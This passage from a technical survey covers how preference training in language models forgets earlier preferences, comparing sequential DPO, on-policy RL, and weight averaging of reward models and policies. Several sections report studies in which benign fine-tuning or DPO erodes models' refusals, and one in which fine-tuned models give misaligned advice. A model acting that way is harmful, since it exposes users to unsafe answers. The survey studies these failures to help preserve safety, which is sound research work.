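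COPR and LifeAlign would respond differently if people reversed a preference. Suppose labelers no longer prefer six-step answers about stains, but COPR's memory still holds the old ranking. As the policy learns to give shorter answers, it moves away from the old target, and λ rises, which pulls it back. The developer can fix this by deleting the outdated prompts from memory once someone has identified them.

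LifeAlign's focal loss allows a reversal. When the new label disagrees with what the model has learned, the margin is negative and the loss pushes slightly harder than DPO's. But the filter halves an update that undoes an earlier one, because the two lie along the same direction. Deleting old prompts from the replay buffer wouldn't change that. The stored updates mix everything the model learned from a dataset, so a developer can't remove just the part that concerns stains.

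*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids the difficulty for a single user's preferences by keeping them in an explicit memory outside the model's parameters. When a user's favorite drink changes, the agent revises the memory entry. This works for facts that fit in a record, but a general taste for shorter answers, learned from thousands of comparisons, has no single entry to revise.

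## Which earlier preferences a later preference dataset weakens

A second round of preference training can strengthen the first round's preferences as well as weaken them. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (*Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, 2026) trained a model on two preference datasets in turn, using ordinary DPO without protection against forgetting. They repeated this for four pairs of datasets, in both orders, and tracked how the earlier preference changed.

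### Four pairs of objectives

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter, which has about 1% as many parameters as the model. The datasets covered four kinds of relationship:

- In HH-RLHF, the two objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, with almost no prompts in common.
- In HelpSteer2, they are verbosity and coherence.
- PKU-SafeRLHF also covers harmlessness and helpfulness, but many of its harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer.
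- In UltraFeedback, they are instruction following and honesty, which often favor the same answers.

Each round used the previous round's policy as the DPO reference, but Bhandari and colleagues used the original model as the reference for evaluation. They measured each pair's DPO margin, which is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. A margin of zero means the policy favors the chosen answer as much as the original model did. With β at 0.3, a margin of 0.925 means training multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by about 22 in a typical pair. Relative accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, counting ties as half, so the original model scores 50%.

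| Dataset | Earlier preference, then later one | Earlier preference's margin, after round 1 → round 2 | Its relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
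| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 14.1 → 16.9 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, honesty | 8.2 → 15.1 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction following | 5.3 → 13.1 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, helpfulness training removed 24% of the harmlessness margin, while harmlessness training removed 69% of the helpfulness margin. No pair in these datasets appears with opposite labels, so people hadn't reversed their judgments. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with the same training settings, the harmlessness margin grew after helpfulness training. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this partly to the strength of the harmlessness signal, which produced a first-round margin 15 times as large as on HH-RLHF.

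The average margin can rise while relative accuracy falls, because very large gains on some pairs can outweigh losses on many others. When harmlessness was trained second on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled, but relative accuracy fell by almost 10 points.

### Conflict or recency?

Training order affected the final model less than you would expect from the drops. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness ended with a margin of 0.23 when it was trained first and only 0.28 when it was trained last. Harmlessness ended slightly higher when it was trained first, at 0.71 against 0.61. Across all four datasets, changing the order changed a preference's final relative accuracy by less than 4 points. The large drop in helpfulness therefore seems to come mainly from a conflict between the two datasets, and much less from their order. The experiment didn't include a model trained on both datasets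 together, which would show how much of the drop is avoidable.

This fits the earlier result that rewards add up when the anchor moves. That result implies that a new dataset should shift an old margin by the same amount whether or not the model has already learned the old preference. Bhandari and colleagues scored both objectives after every round, so this prediction can be checked against their figures.

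| Old preference | New dataset | Shift in old margin if the new dataset comes first | Shift if it comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | −0.51 | −0.50 |
| Verbosity | Coherence | −0.36 | −0.27 |
| Coherence | Verbosity | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness | +1.32 | +2.86 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness | +0.76 | +0.61 |
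| Instruction following | Honesty | +6.15 | +6.92 |
| Honesty | Instruction following | +7.47 | +7.78 |

The direction matches in all eight cases, and the size is within about 25% in five. The harmlessness preference in PKU-SafeRLHF may have survived because the helpfulness data also favored safer answers, and not just because the preference was strong. A developer could use this as a low-compute warning test by training a temporary adapter on the new dataset alone, starting from the original model, and scoring the old pairs. The test can underestimate a loss, as it did for coherence. Verbosity training by itself barely affected the coherence preference, but it removed more than a fifth of that preference's margin once the model had learned it. Each condition had a single random seed, so some of the mismatches may be noise.

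### Which pairs change most

For individual pairs, Bhandari and colleagues used a different margin, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's, with no reference model. They sorted the pairs by this margin after round one, split them into four equal groups, and calculated how much each group changed in round two.

When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the group with the weakest preferences didn't change on average, while the group with the strongest lost 0.093. On UltraFeedback, the strongest group also changed most, but it gained 0.81 in one order and 1.03 in the other, compared with 0.11 and 0.02 for the weakest group.

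Some of the pairs selected for having the highest scores after round one scored that high by chance, and their scores tend to drop later. This may explain part of the loss on HH-RLHF, though not the gains on UltraFeedback.

Averages also hide changes in both directions. When a reward model was trained on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data after its harmlessness data, the average harmlessness margin fell, but 47.5% of the pairs improved. A small average change can still include many pairs that got worse, and developers should check whether those pairs share a topic.

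On HelpSteer2, whether coherence training appears to weaken the verbosity preference depends on which margin is used. After that training, the average verbosity margin against the original model fell, but the per-token margin improved for 61% of pairs. Length could explain the difference. If a chosen answer has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and every token's log-probability falls by 0.01, the chosen total minus the rejected total falls by 2, while the per-token difference stays the same. Developers should check both margins when a preference concerns length.

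### Gradients at right angles

One possible cause of forgetting is that the two datasets pull the parameters in opposite directions. Bhandari and colleagues tested this in round two by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradient from the new data and the gradient from a fixed batch of old pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Each of the eight runs averaged between −0.007 and +0.028.

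The researchers conclude that direct opposition between the old and new data is probably not the main reason earlier preferences weaken. They suggest gradual drift, unequal signal strength or the lack of old data in round two as possible causes. They call the evidence suggestive because they measured only the adapter's parameters and used a single batch of old pairs.

Gradients at right angles are also weak evidence that an update is safe. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that unrelated updates to a model with billions of parameters are nearly at right angles by default. It proves that such updates can still damage safety if safety depends on a few sensitive directions and the curvature of the new loss gradually bends training toward them. Under those conditions, the lower bound on early damage grows with the fourth power of training time,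 so doubling the training time multiplies that bound by 16.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the adapter's change in round two with the adapter after round one, and again found them at right angles. This adds little evidence, because the adapter after round one was still mostly its random starting values. With the usual LoRA initialization, an adapter of this shape starts with a norm of about 48.9, and the trained adapters had norms of 48.8 to 49.4. Comparing the change in round two with the change in round one would be a better test.

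### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Later training can weaken a safety preference even when the new data has nothing to do with safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gave early evidence of this. After one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of test requests. Adding 250 safety examples to the training data lowered the rate to 21.8%, still higher than before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

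The problem persists in newer open models, but it depends on the data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instructions like Alpaca's caused most of the damage, while math problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. Runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed by up to 26 points, which is a reason for caution about any forgetting result from a single run.

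Cao and colleagues then tested whether the models' internal activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a simple classifier to each original model's activations and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 models. Just before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

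The loss therefore appears to occur between recognizing a harmful request and declining it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, since a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the separation at the last token of the request also shrank somewhat, to a median of 84% in the weakened models.

If the underlying distinction survives, restoring refusals should take few examples, as Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Training all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples raised its rate of unsafe answers from 6% to 75%. In recovery tests, 10 safety examples were enough to bring the rate to zero after a 100-example fine-tune, and 50 were enough after a 5,000-example one. However, the original fine-tuning was harsh, and also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,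 from 69% to 55%.

Guo and colleagues also selected the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The rate of unsafe answers still reached 53%, compared with 76% for a random selection in the same test. Conflict made the damage worse but wasn't necessary for it, which agrees with Bhandari and colleagues' tentative conclusion.

With a LoRA adapter instead of full training, the rate was 2% after 100 examples but reached 45% after 5,000. Adapter-only experiments on preference data may therefore understate the effect of full training. All three studies used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether a preference dataset on harmless topics would weaken refusals as much.

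### Choosing pairs that cost less general ability

Preference training can also reduce general abilities such as math and coding, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) examines which preference pairs are responsible. The researchers ranked the HH-RLHF pairs by each of three features, split each ranking into fifths, and used DPO to train a separate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy on each fifth. The table shows the average loss across five ability benchmarks and the gain in accuracy on held-out preference pairs, both in percentage points.

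| Feature of the pair | Ability lost, lowest fifth → highest fifth | Preference accuracy gained, lowest fifth → highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the original model favors either answer | 0.1 → 3.5 | 3.3 → 1.8 |
| Difference in length between the answers | 0.4 → 2.2 | 3.2 → 3.1 |
| Similarity in wording to general benchmarks | 1.0 → 0.9 | 3.8 → 1.7 |

The most harmful pairs were those on which the original model already had a strong preference. When the model already favors the chosen answer, more training adds little but still changes the parameters. In this experiment, these pairs carried more risk than pairs where the model strongly favored the rejected answer, even though reversing that preference takes a large change.

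Kim and colleagues' method, BALIGN, combines the three features into a risk score and trains only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. On the harmlessness data, training Llama on all the pairs lowered general ability by 5.4 points and raised preference accuracy by 8.7. Training on a random 5% lowered ability by 1.1 points and raised accuracy by 7.0, while training on BALIGN's 5% lowered ability by 0.9 and raised accuracy by 10.8. Most of the protection for general ability came from training on less data, and selection mainly helped the policy learn the new preference. Selection protected general ability more on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than on Llama: Qwen lost 1.5 points with all the data, 0.7 with a random sample and 0.1 with BALIGN.

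BALIGN's filter could be counterproductive when people have changed their minds. To correct an outdated preference, a developer needs the pairs in which the model strongly favors the answer that people now reject. BALIGN treats these pairs as risky and gives them at most a third of the weight it gives pairs in which the model's preference is equally strong but agrees with the label.

### What fixed answers can and cannot show

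Bhandari and colleagues calculated the policy's probabilities for existing answers instead of having it write new ones. This avoids sampling noise and the need for a judge whose standards could shift, and it lets researchers follow the same pair through every round. It is also the right test for a developer who uses the DPO policy as an implicit reward model to rank existing answers.

The margin is a weaker guide to what users will see, because it depends only on the gap between two answers. If the chosen answer's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and the rejected answer's falls from 0.10 to 0.001, the odds in favor of the chosen answer rise from 2 to 20. But the policy now gives some other answer about 98% of the time, and the margin doesn't measure whether those other answers are better or worse.

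In *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers that were in neither half of the pair. The main cause was pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations, and removing those pairs largely prevented the problem. The rise in the harmlessness margin on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 14.1 to 16.9, therefore does not show that the policy refused more often.

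Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, propose a modified loss that keeps the chosen answer more probable, but find that it reduces the margin. The margin can therefore fall while the policy becomes more likely to give the preferred answer. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) similarly shows that one policy can have a lower DPO loss than another but win fewer comparisons with the answers it generates.

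Another reason for caution is that the original Llama model in Kim and colleagues' experiments gave the preferred answer a higher total probability in only 45% of the harmlessness pairs, worse than guessing, although its developers had already trained it for safety. Total probability tends to favor shorter answers, and both answers in an old dataset may be unlike anything a model would write.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) compared both measures directly in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, a small study of a different kind of training. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. On nine test prompts, all three copies gave a fixed good answer and a fixed bad answer almost the same average probability per token, with margins between −0.02 and 0.01. When the copies wrote their own answers to those prompts, 39% to 51% were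 misaligned. In this study, frequent bad behavior therefore accompanied a near-zero margin, which could easily look like indifference between the two answers.

Developers can detect part of the problem without extra computation by tracking the chosen answer's log-probability, which the margin calculation already requires. If it falls along with the rejected answer's, they need to sample new answers to find out which ones have become more likely instead.

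## Whether on-policy training protects earlier behavior

In on-policy training, a model learns from answers it has just written. In off-policy training, the answers come from somewhere else, such as human writers, another model or an old version of the same model. PPO and most other reinforcement-learning (RL) methods for language models are on-policy. Supervised fine-tuning is usually off-policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out that DPO on a fixed preference dataset is also off-policy. Developers can bring DPO closer to on-policy training by having the model write new answers after each update and collecting preferences on those.

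### Less forgetting for the same new skill

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning and dozens with GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. Because a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, they compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that each method achieved. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task with RL, but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all after math training.

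In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the supervised models on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The losses are averages over other tasks, including two safety tests, and a negative loss means performance improved.

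| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Of these tests, AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat answers with GPT-4's, comes closest to measuring human preference. The original model won 41.6% of comparisons. After RL on any of the three tasks, it won 41% to 43%. After supervised fine-tuning, it won 23.5%, 11.6% and 0%, in the table's order. The 0% came after training on arithmetic puzzles, probably because the model had started answering everything in the puzzle format, not because it had lost all ability to chat.

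### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. They measured the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned models on the new task's prompts, which requires no old data. To test this measure over hundreds of runs, they trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. They accepted any digit of the right parity as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways.

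KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with at most 58% for the size of the change in the weights and at most 55% for changes in internal activations. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Supervised fine-tuning on correct digit labels, constructed to have the smallest possible KL from the starting network, caused even less forgetting than RL. This is good evidence that RL itself gives no special protection against forgetting, and that any method that stays equally close to the starting network should do as well.

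KL and forgetting were more loosely related in *Retaining by Doing*, with a correlation of 0.52. For example, RL on arithmetic puzzles moved a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by 34.9 nats and lowered its score on other tasks by 0.9 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own general-knowledge answers moved it by 3.0 nats but lowered that score by 14.0 points. KL adds up over the tokens of an answer, so differences in length may explain part of this. A KL limit that works for one preference dataset may therefore be wrong for the next.

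### Why sampling from the policy keeps it close

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time and uses two correct phrasings 30% and 10% of the time. If it trains on its own correct answers, the target is 75% for the first phrasing and 25% for the second. This target is 0.92 nats from the original model, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no policy that is always correct can be closer. Training on a supervised dataset that contains only the rarer phrasing gives the same accuracy but moves the model 2.30 nats away.

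The anchoring formula gives the same target when rewards are 0 or 1 and β approaches zero. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that repeated RL updates converge to the nearest policy that is always correct, but only for a convenient family of policies that generally doesn't include neural networks.

Chen, Razin and colleagues found that sampling answers from the starting model once and training on the correct ones did not prevent forgetting, although this argument predicts that it would. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it trained on the larger model's answers. It had moved 39.3 nats from the starting model, compared with 4.1 under RL, so it had not simply learned the distribution that its training data came from. It may have memorized the few sampled answers to each prompt. Generating new answers at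 the start of each pass over the data reduced forgetting to little or none, and took much less compute than sampling at every step.

The KL penalty contributed little. Removing it from GRPO barely changed the results, except when Llama models trained on following instructions.

These findings are surprising because RL's objective would seem more likely than that of supervised fine-tuning to make a policy abandon old behavior. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(target ‖ policy), which heavily penalizes a policy for giving low probability to anything the target produces, so the policy spreads out to cover it. RL minimizes KL(policy ‖ target), which is called mode-seeking because it lets a policy concentrate on one peak, or mode, of the target and leave out the others.

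Chen, Razin and colleagues use bell curves to show that whether on-policy training protects old behavior depends on the starting policy. In their example, old behavior is a peak at −3 and new behavior is a peak at 3.5. They trained the policy until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy made of a single curve had to leave the old peak to reach the new one, and it lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak under the RL objective and 0.64 under the supervised objective.

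The results differed for a policy made of two curves, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5. The RL objective moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the old curve almost unchanged, while the supervised objective also took probability from the old curve and lost 0.12. The two-curve case is probably more realistic, because a language model has many ways of answering. When the spare curve started farther from the new peak, RL began to cause forgetting too.

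The RL objective preserves earlier behavior only if the target distribution still includes it. If the target contained only the new behavior, the objective would shift all of the policy's probability toward that behavior. In preference training, the reward model defines the target, so if it no longer scores an old answer highly, training on samples from the policy won't preserve that answer.

### Forgetting on newer tasks

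Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests made RL look less prone to forgetting than it is. One study of models that handle images and text used datasets two to seven years older than its model, so the model might have seen similar material in pretraining. Another used a single jigsaw task. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models in turn on five datasets from 2025 that the models initially did poorly on, covering medical images, navigation, math, puzzles and financial charts. These are the average accuracies for the 4-billion-parameter model.

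| Method | Each task when just learned | All tasks at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | −22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −6.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −14.1 |
| CPO, their method | 69.7 | 67.3 | −2.4 |

Models trained with RL clearly do forget. Under GSPO, accuracy on navigation fell from 86% to 43%. Supervised fine-tuning caused far more forgetting, but the size of RL's advantage is uncertain here because the supervised models were trained on answers without reasoning, while the RL models reasoned before answering.

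The studies also measured different kinds of loss. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* mostly measured the loss of abilities that the models had before the experiment, while Luo and colleagues measured the loss of skills learned a few hundred steps earlier. A preference from the previous round of training is more like a recently learned skill, so Luo and colleagues' less reassuring figures may be the better guide.

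Luo and colleagues blame the usual KL penalty, which covers only prompts from the new task. They prove that KL on the old prompts limits the loss there. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward can fall by at most

√( answer length × average KL per token / 2 )

For 200-token answers, a KL divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 10 points. At 0.01 per token, the limit is 100 points, which is the largest loss possible.

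They conclude that a penalty on new prompts fails to reduce forgetting, but in their own results it cut forgetting from 10.9 to 6.5 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 11.6 to 6.5 in the 2-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model, the penalty also limited learning so much that final accuracy was lower than without it.

CPO is an alternative that stores no old data. After each task, it selects the 2.5% of values in each parameter matrix that changed most and penalizes later changes to them. Selecting the same number of values at random gave a final average of 56.2, barely better than GSPO alone, so the choice of values matters.

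### Preparing a policy for later updates

All these methods act during the later update, which a different team or a customer may control. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, change the first round of training instead. Their method, FRPO, looks for a policy whose reward stays high even after the most damaging update within a fixed KL distance. That worst case has an exact solution, and for each prompt FRPO maximizes

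−λ log( average of exp(−reward/λ) )

minus the usual KL penalty. A smaller λ puts more weight on bad answers. With λ at 0.2, a policy that always earns 0.8 scores 0.8. A policy that earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise has a higher average, 0.9, but scores only 0.45. Its rare failures make it fragile, because a small later update can make them common.

Sabbaghi and colleagues first used either FRPO or GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, rewarding safety on the harmful ones and helpfulness on the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on everyday instructions or grade-school math. After fine-tuning, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models, and those fine-tuned on everyday instructions also scored higher on helpfulness. Mistral still learned the math task with FRPO, reaching 56.2%, compared with 55.5% with GRPO.

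The clearest results come from a model trained on math and then fine-tuned on code. When the math training used GRPO, math accuracy fell from 73.0% to 42.3% after the fine-tuning. With FRPO and λ at 2, it fell only to 64.5%, and coding accuracy was almost the same, at 62.4% against 62.5%. Math accuracy was higher than with GRPO at all seven values of λ, but it ranged from 44.5% to 64.5%, so a poor choice of λ could lose most of the benefit.

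### From correct answers to preferences

Most of these experiments reward answers that a program can check, and the theory depends on this. When many answers are equally correct, RL can settle on the policy closest to the old one among those that give only correct answers. A preference reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so without a KL penalty the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, however far that is from the old policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on their own answers still drifted far when the penalty was very weak.

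Sabbaghi and colleagues ran the most direct test on preferences. They took Mistral policies already trained for safety and trained them on 15,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, using GRPO and a helpfulness reward model. Although this second round was on-policy, safety scores fell for every policy. Answers grew longer, and those to harmful requests became more detailed. FRPO with a small λ preserved more safety but gained slightly less helpfulness. On-policy training therefore doesn't prevent one preference from displacing another when the two conflict.

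Evidence on fixed preference pairs is mixed. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO, on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers. It caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. DPO might do better because, unlike SimPO, it uses a reference model. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a pipeline for continually updating models, reports that DPO preserved general abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning, even when the supervised data included general replay examples. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* suggests that fixed pairs may have an advantage because they can shift a policy toward preferred answers without the exploration that might make it forget others. Bhandari and colleagues found both losses and gains with sequential DPO, so the relationship between the datasets matters as well as the source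 of the answers.

On-policy training has a weakness when people reverse a preference. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that even preference methods that use fresh answers can't easily teach behavior the model rarely produces. Suppose labelers now want one sentence about the wine stain, but the policy gives six steps 99.9% of the time. With eight sampled answers per prompt, fewer than 1% of prompts would produce a one-sentence answer to reward, while a fixed preference pair always includes one.

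A low KL can also be a bad sign when people's preferences have changed. Cutting the share of six-step answers from 95% to 5% requires a KL of at least 2.65 nats on that prompt, so a developer who rejects updates with a large KL would reject a correct one. CPO and FRPO have a similar drawback, since they protect whatever the earlier reward favored, including preferences people have since dropped.

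Developers can combine off-policy and on-policy training. The *Thomson* pipeline first uses DPO on existing preference pairs to teach behavior that would take many samples to find, such as the model's identity and output format, and then continues with RL.

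## Averaging old and new model weights

A developer who has kept the model from before an update can mix it with the updated one, and needs no training data to do so. The simplest mix is linear interpolation:

θ = (1 − a) × θ_old + a × θ_new

Here θ stands for all of a model's parameters, and a is a number from 0 to 1. At a = 0.5, every parameter is the average of its old and new values.

What the mix retains depends on where the new model came from. If the developer fine-tuned the new model from the old one, the formula is the same as

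θ = θ_old + a × (θ_new − θ_old)

If the developer trains the new model starting from the old one, averaging their weights with a fraction a on the new model gives the old model plus a fraction a of the update. If the developer trains both models separately from a common starting point, the average contains a fraction 1 − a of the old training update and a fraction a of the new one, which weakens the effects of both.

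### Keeping both preferences, or neither

A reward model with three parameters is enough to show how averaging can succeed or fail. It gives an answer about the wine stain the score

score = v × (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)

where x₁ is 1 if the answer warns the reader to test the cleaner first, x₂ is 1 if the answer is short, and both are otherwise 0. The old dataset favors warnings, and the new one favors short answers.

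| Model | u₁ | u₂ | v | Points for a warning | Points for being short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New model X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of old and X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New model Y | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of old and Y | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the weights of the old and new models keeps both preferences but weakens them. The predicted share of labelers who pick the better answer falls from 73% to 62%.

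X and Y give identical scores to any given answer, because flipping the signs of u₂ and v together leaves the score unchanged. But averaging the old model with Y cancels v, so the averaged model scores every answer zero. Real networks have a vast number of equivalent versions, such as those with the same hidden units in a different order. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually stay close enough to share a version, but models trained from scratch usually don't.

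Researchers call the favorable case linear mode connectivity. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, a Google DeepMind paper on averaging reward models, define it for two models and a test set as

accuracy of the mix ≥ (1 − a) × accuracy of model 1 + a × accuracy of model 2

They note that the condition fails for networks trained from scratch, even if both start from the same random parameters. *Agentic-VLA* (2026), which adapts robot policies to new tasks, similarly calls averaging independently trained networks fragile. It mixes only policies that started from the same pretrained model and changed little afterward, then trains the resulting policy further.

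Linear mode connectivity alone is a weak guarantee. Suppose the old reward model gets 74% on the old test set and 60% on the new one, while the updated model gets 65% and 72%. The condition guarantees only that an equal mix gets at least 69.5% and 66%, which are below the better model's score on each test. Averaging is attractive when mixed models score well above the straight line between the two original models' scores. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) found this when mixing two motion-generation models, each tuned to a different preference. Its theoretical explanation requires the loss to be convex along the path between the two models.

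### Averaging out noise in reward models

WARM fine-tunes several reward models on the same preference dataset and averages their parameters:

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

The runs differ in data order, learning rate and other training settings. They all start from the same pretrained model with the same scoring layer, which corresponds to v in the toy example. In the experiments, a large PaLM model compared summaries of Reddit posts instead of human labelers doing so.

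To test the effect of noise, Ramé and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels. A reward model made by averaging two models' parameters fitted fewer of the flipped labels than an ensemble that averaged their scores, and it was more accurate on summaries written by unfamiliar policies. In reinforcement learning with clean labels, a policy trained against an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. The same PaLM model that had labeled the training data judged these comparisons. Averaging ten reward models delayed overoptimization but didn't raise peak performance.

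A simplified two-layer model explains why averaging parameters suppresses rarely learned features more than averaging scores does. Suppose a fraction p of the runs learn a feature of the answers and the rest miss it. The feature's influence is proportional to p if the developer averages scores, but to p² if the developer averages parameters, because averaging parameters weakens both the layer that detects the feature and the layer that scores it. A feature that one run in four learned keeps a quarter of its influence under score averaging and a sixteenth under parameter averaging. A feature that every run learned keeps its full influence under both.

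Suppressing rare features is useful when they are noise. But suppose the four reward models come from four successive preference datasets, and only the latest has learned that people now want short answers. Averaging cuts that preference to a sixteenth of its strength, and would do the same to an old preference that only the first model had learned. WARM's evidence on noise therefore doesn't support averaging as a way to retain preferences, and its explanation gives some reason to expect averaging to weaken them. The problem is smaller if each model was fine-tuned from the one before, since later models may still share the earlier features.

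Ramé and colleagues were more optimistic, citing evidence that weight averaging limits forgetting in other settings. They suggested that WARM "could seamlessly support iterative and evolving preferences", but they trained all their reward models on the same preference data. The closest test is the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues with a fixed labeler, in which averaging reward models from successive rounds did not beat training on the pooled data. Those reward models began with randomly initialized scoring layers. If the initial layers differed between rounds, both the sign problem in the toy example and the age of the data may have made the averaged model worse.

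### One policy for each preference

Better evidence for combining different preferences comes from an earlier method for policies. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one policy for each reward, all from the same starting model, and mixed them afterwards:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N

The weights λ are at least zero and add up to one. The usual alternative is to train a policy on a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, which takes another training run for every trade-off. With rewarded soups, two runs are enough to try any mix of two rewards.

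The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, a small model by current standards. In one experiment, the first reward model judged whether a news summary was complete and the second judged whether it was factual. Mixing the weights of the two policies gave a range of trade-offs above the straight line between them. Rame and colleagues compared this range with the one from training on weighted sums of the rewards, which takes more compute. They measured the area between each set of results and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. Mixing did slightly worse than weighted sums on news articles (0.367 versus 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186).

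In an image-generation test, a policy trained on one measure of beauty scored higher on that measure when its weights were averaged with those of a policy trained on a second measure, which made up 10% or 20% of the average. In image captioning, Rame and colleagues also averaged the models' predictions instead of their weights, which worked better but doubled the computation needed to run the model.

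A developer could apply the same method to preferences from different periods by training one policy on dataset 1 and another on dataset 2, starting both from the original model. When dataset 3 arrives, they would need to train only one new policy. They would have to keep the original model and every policy, but not the old comparisons.

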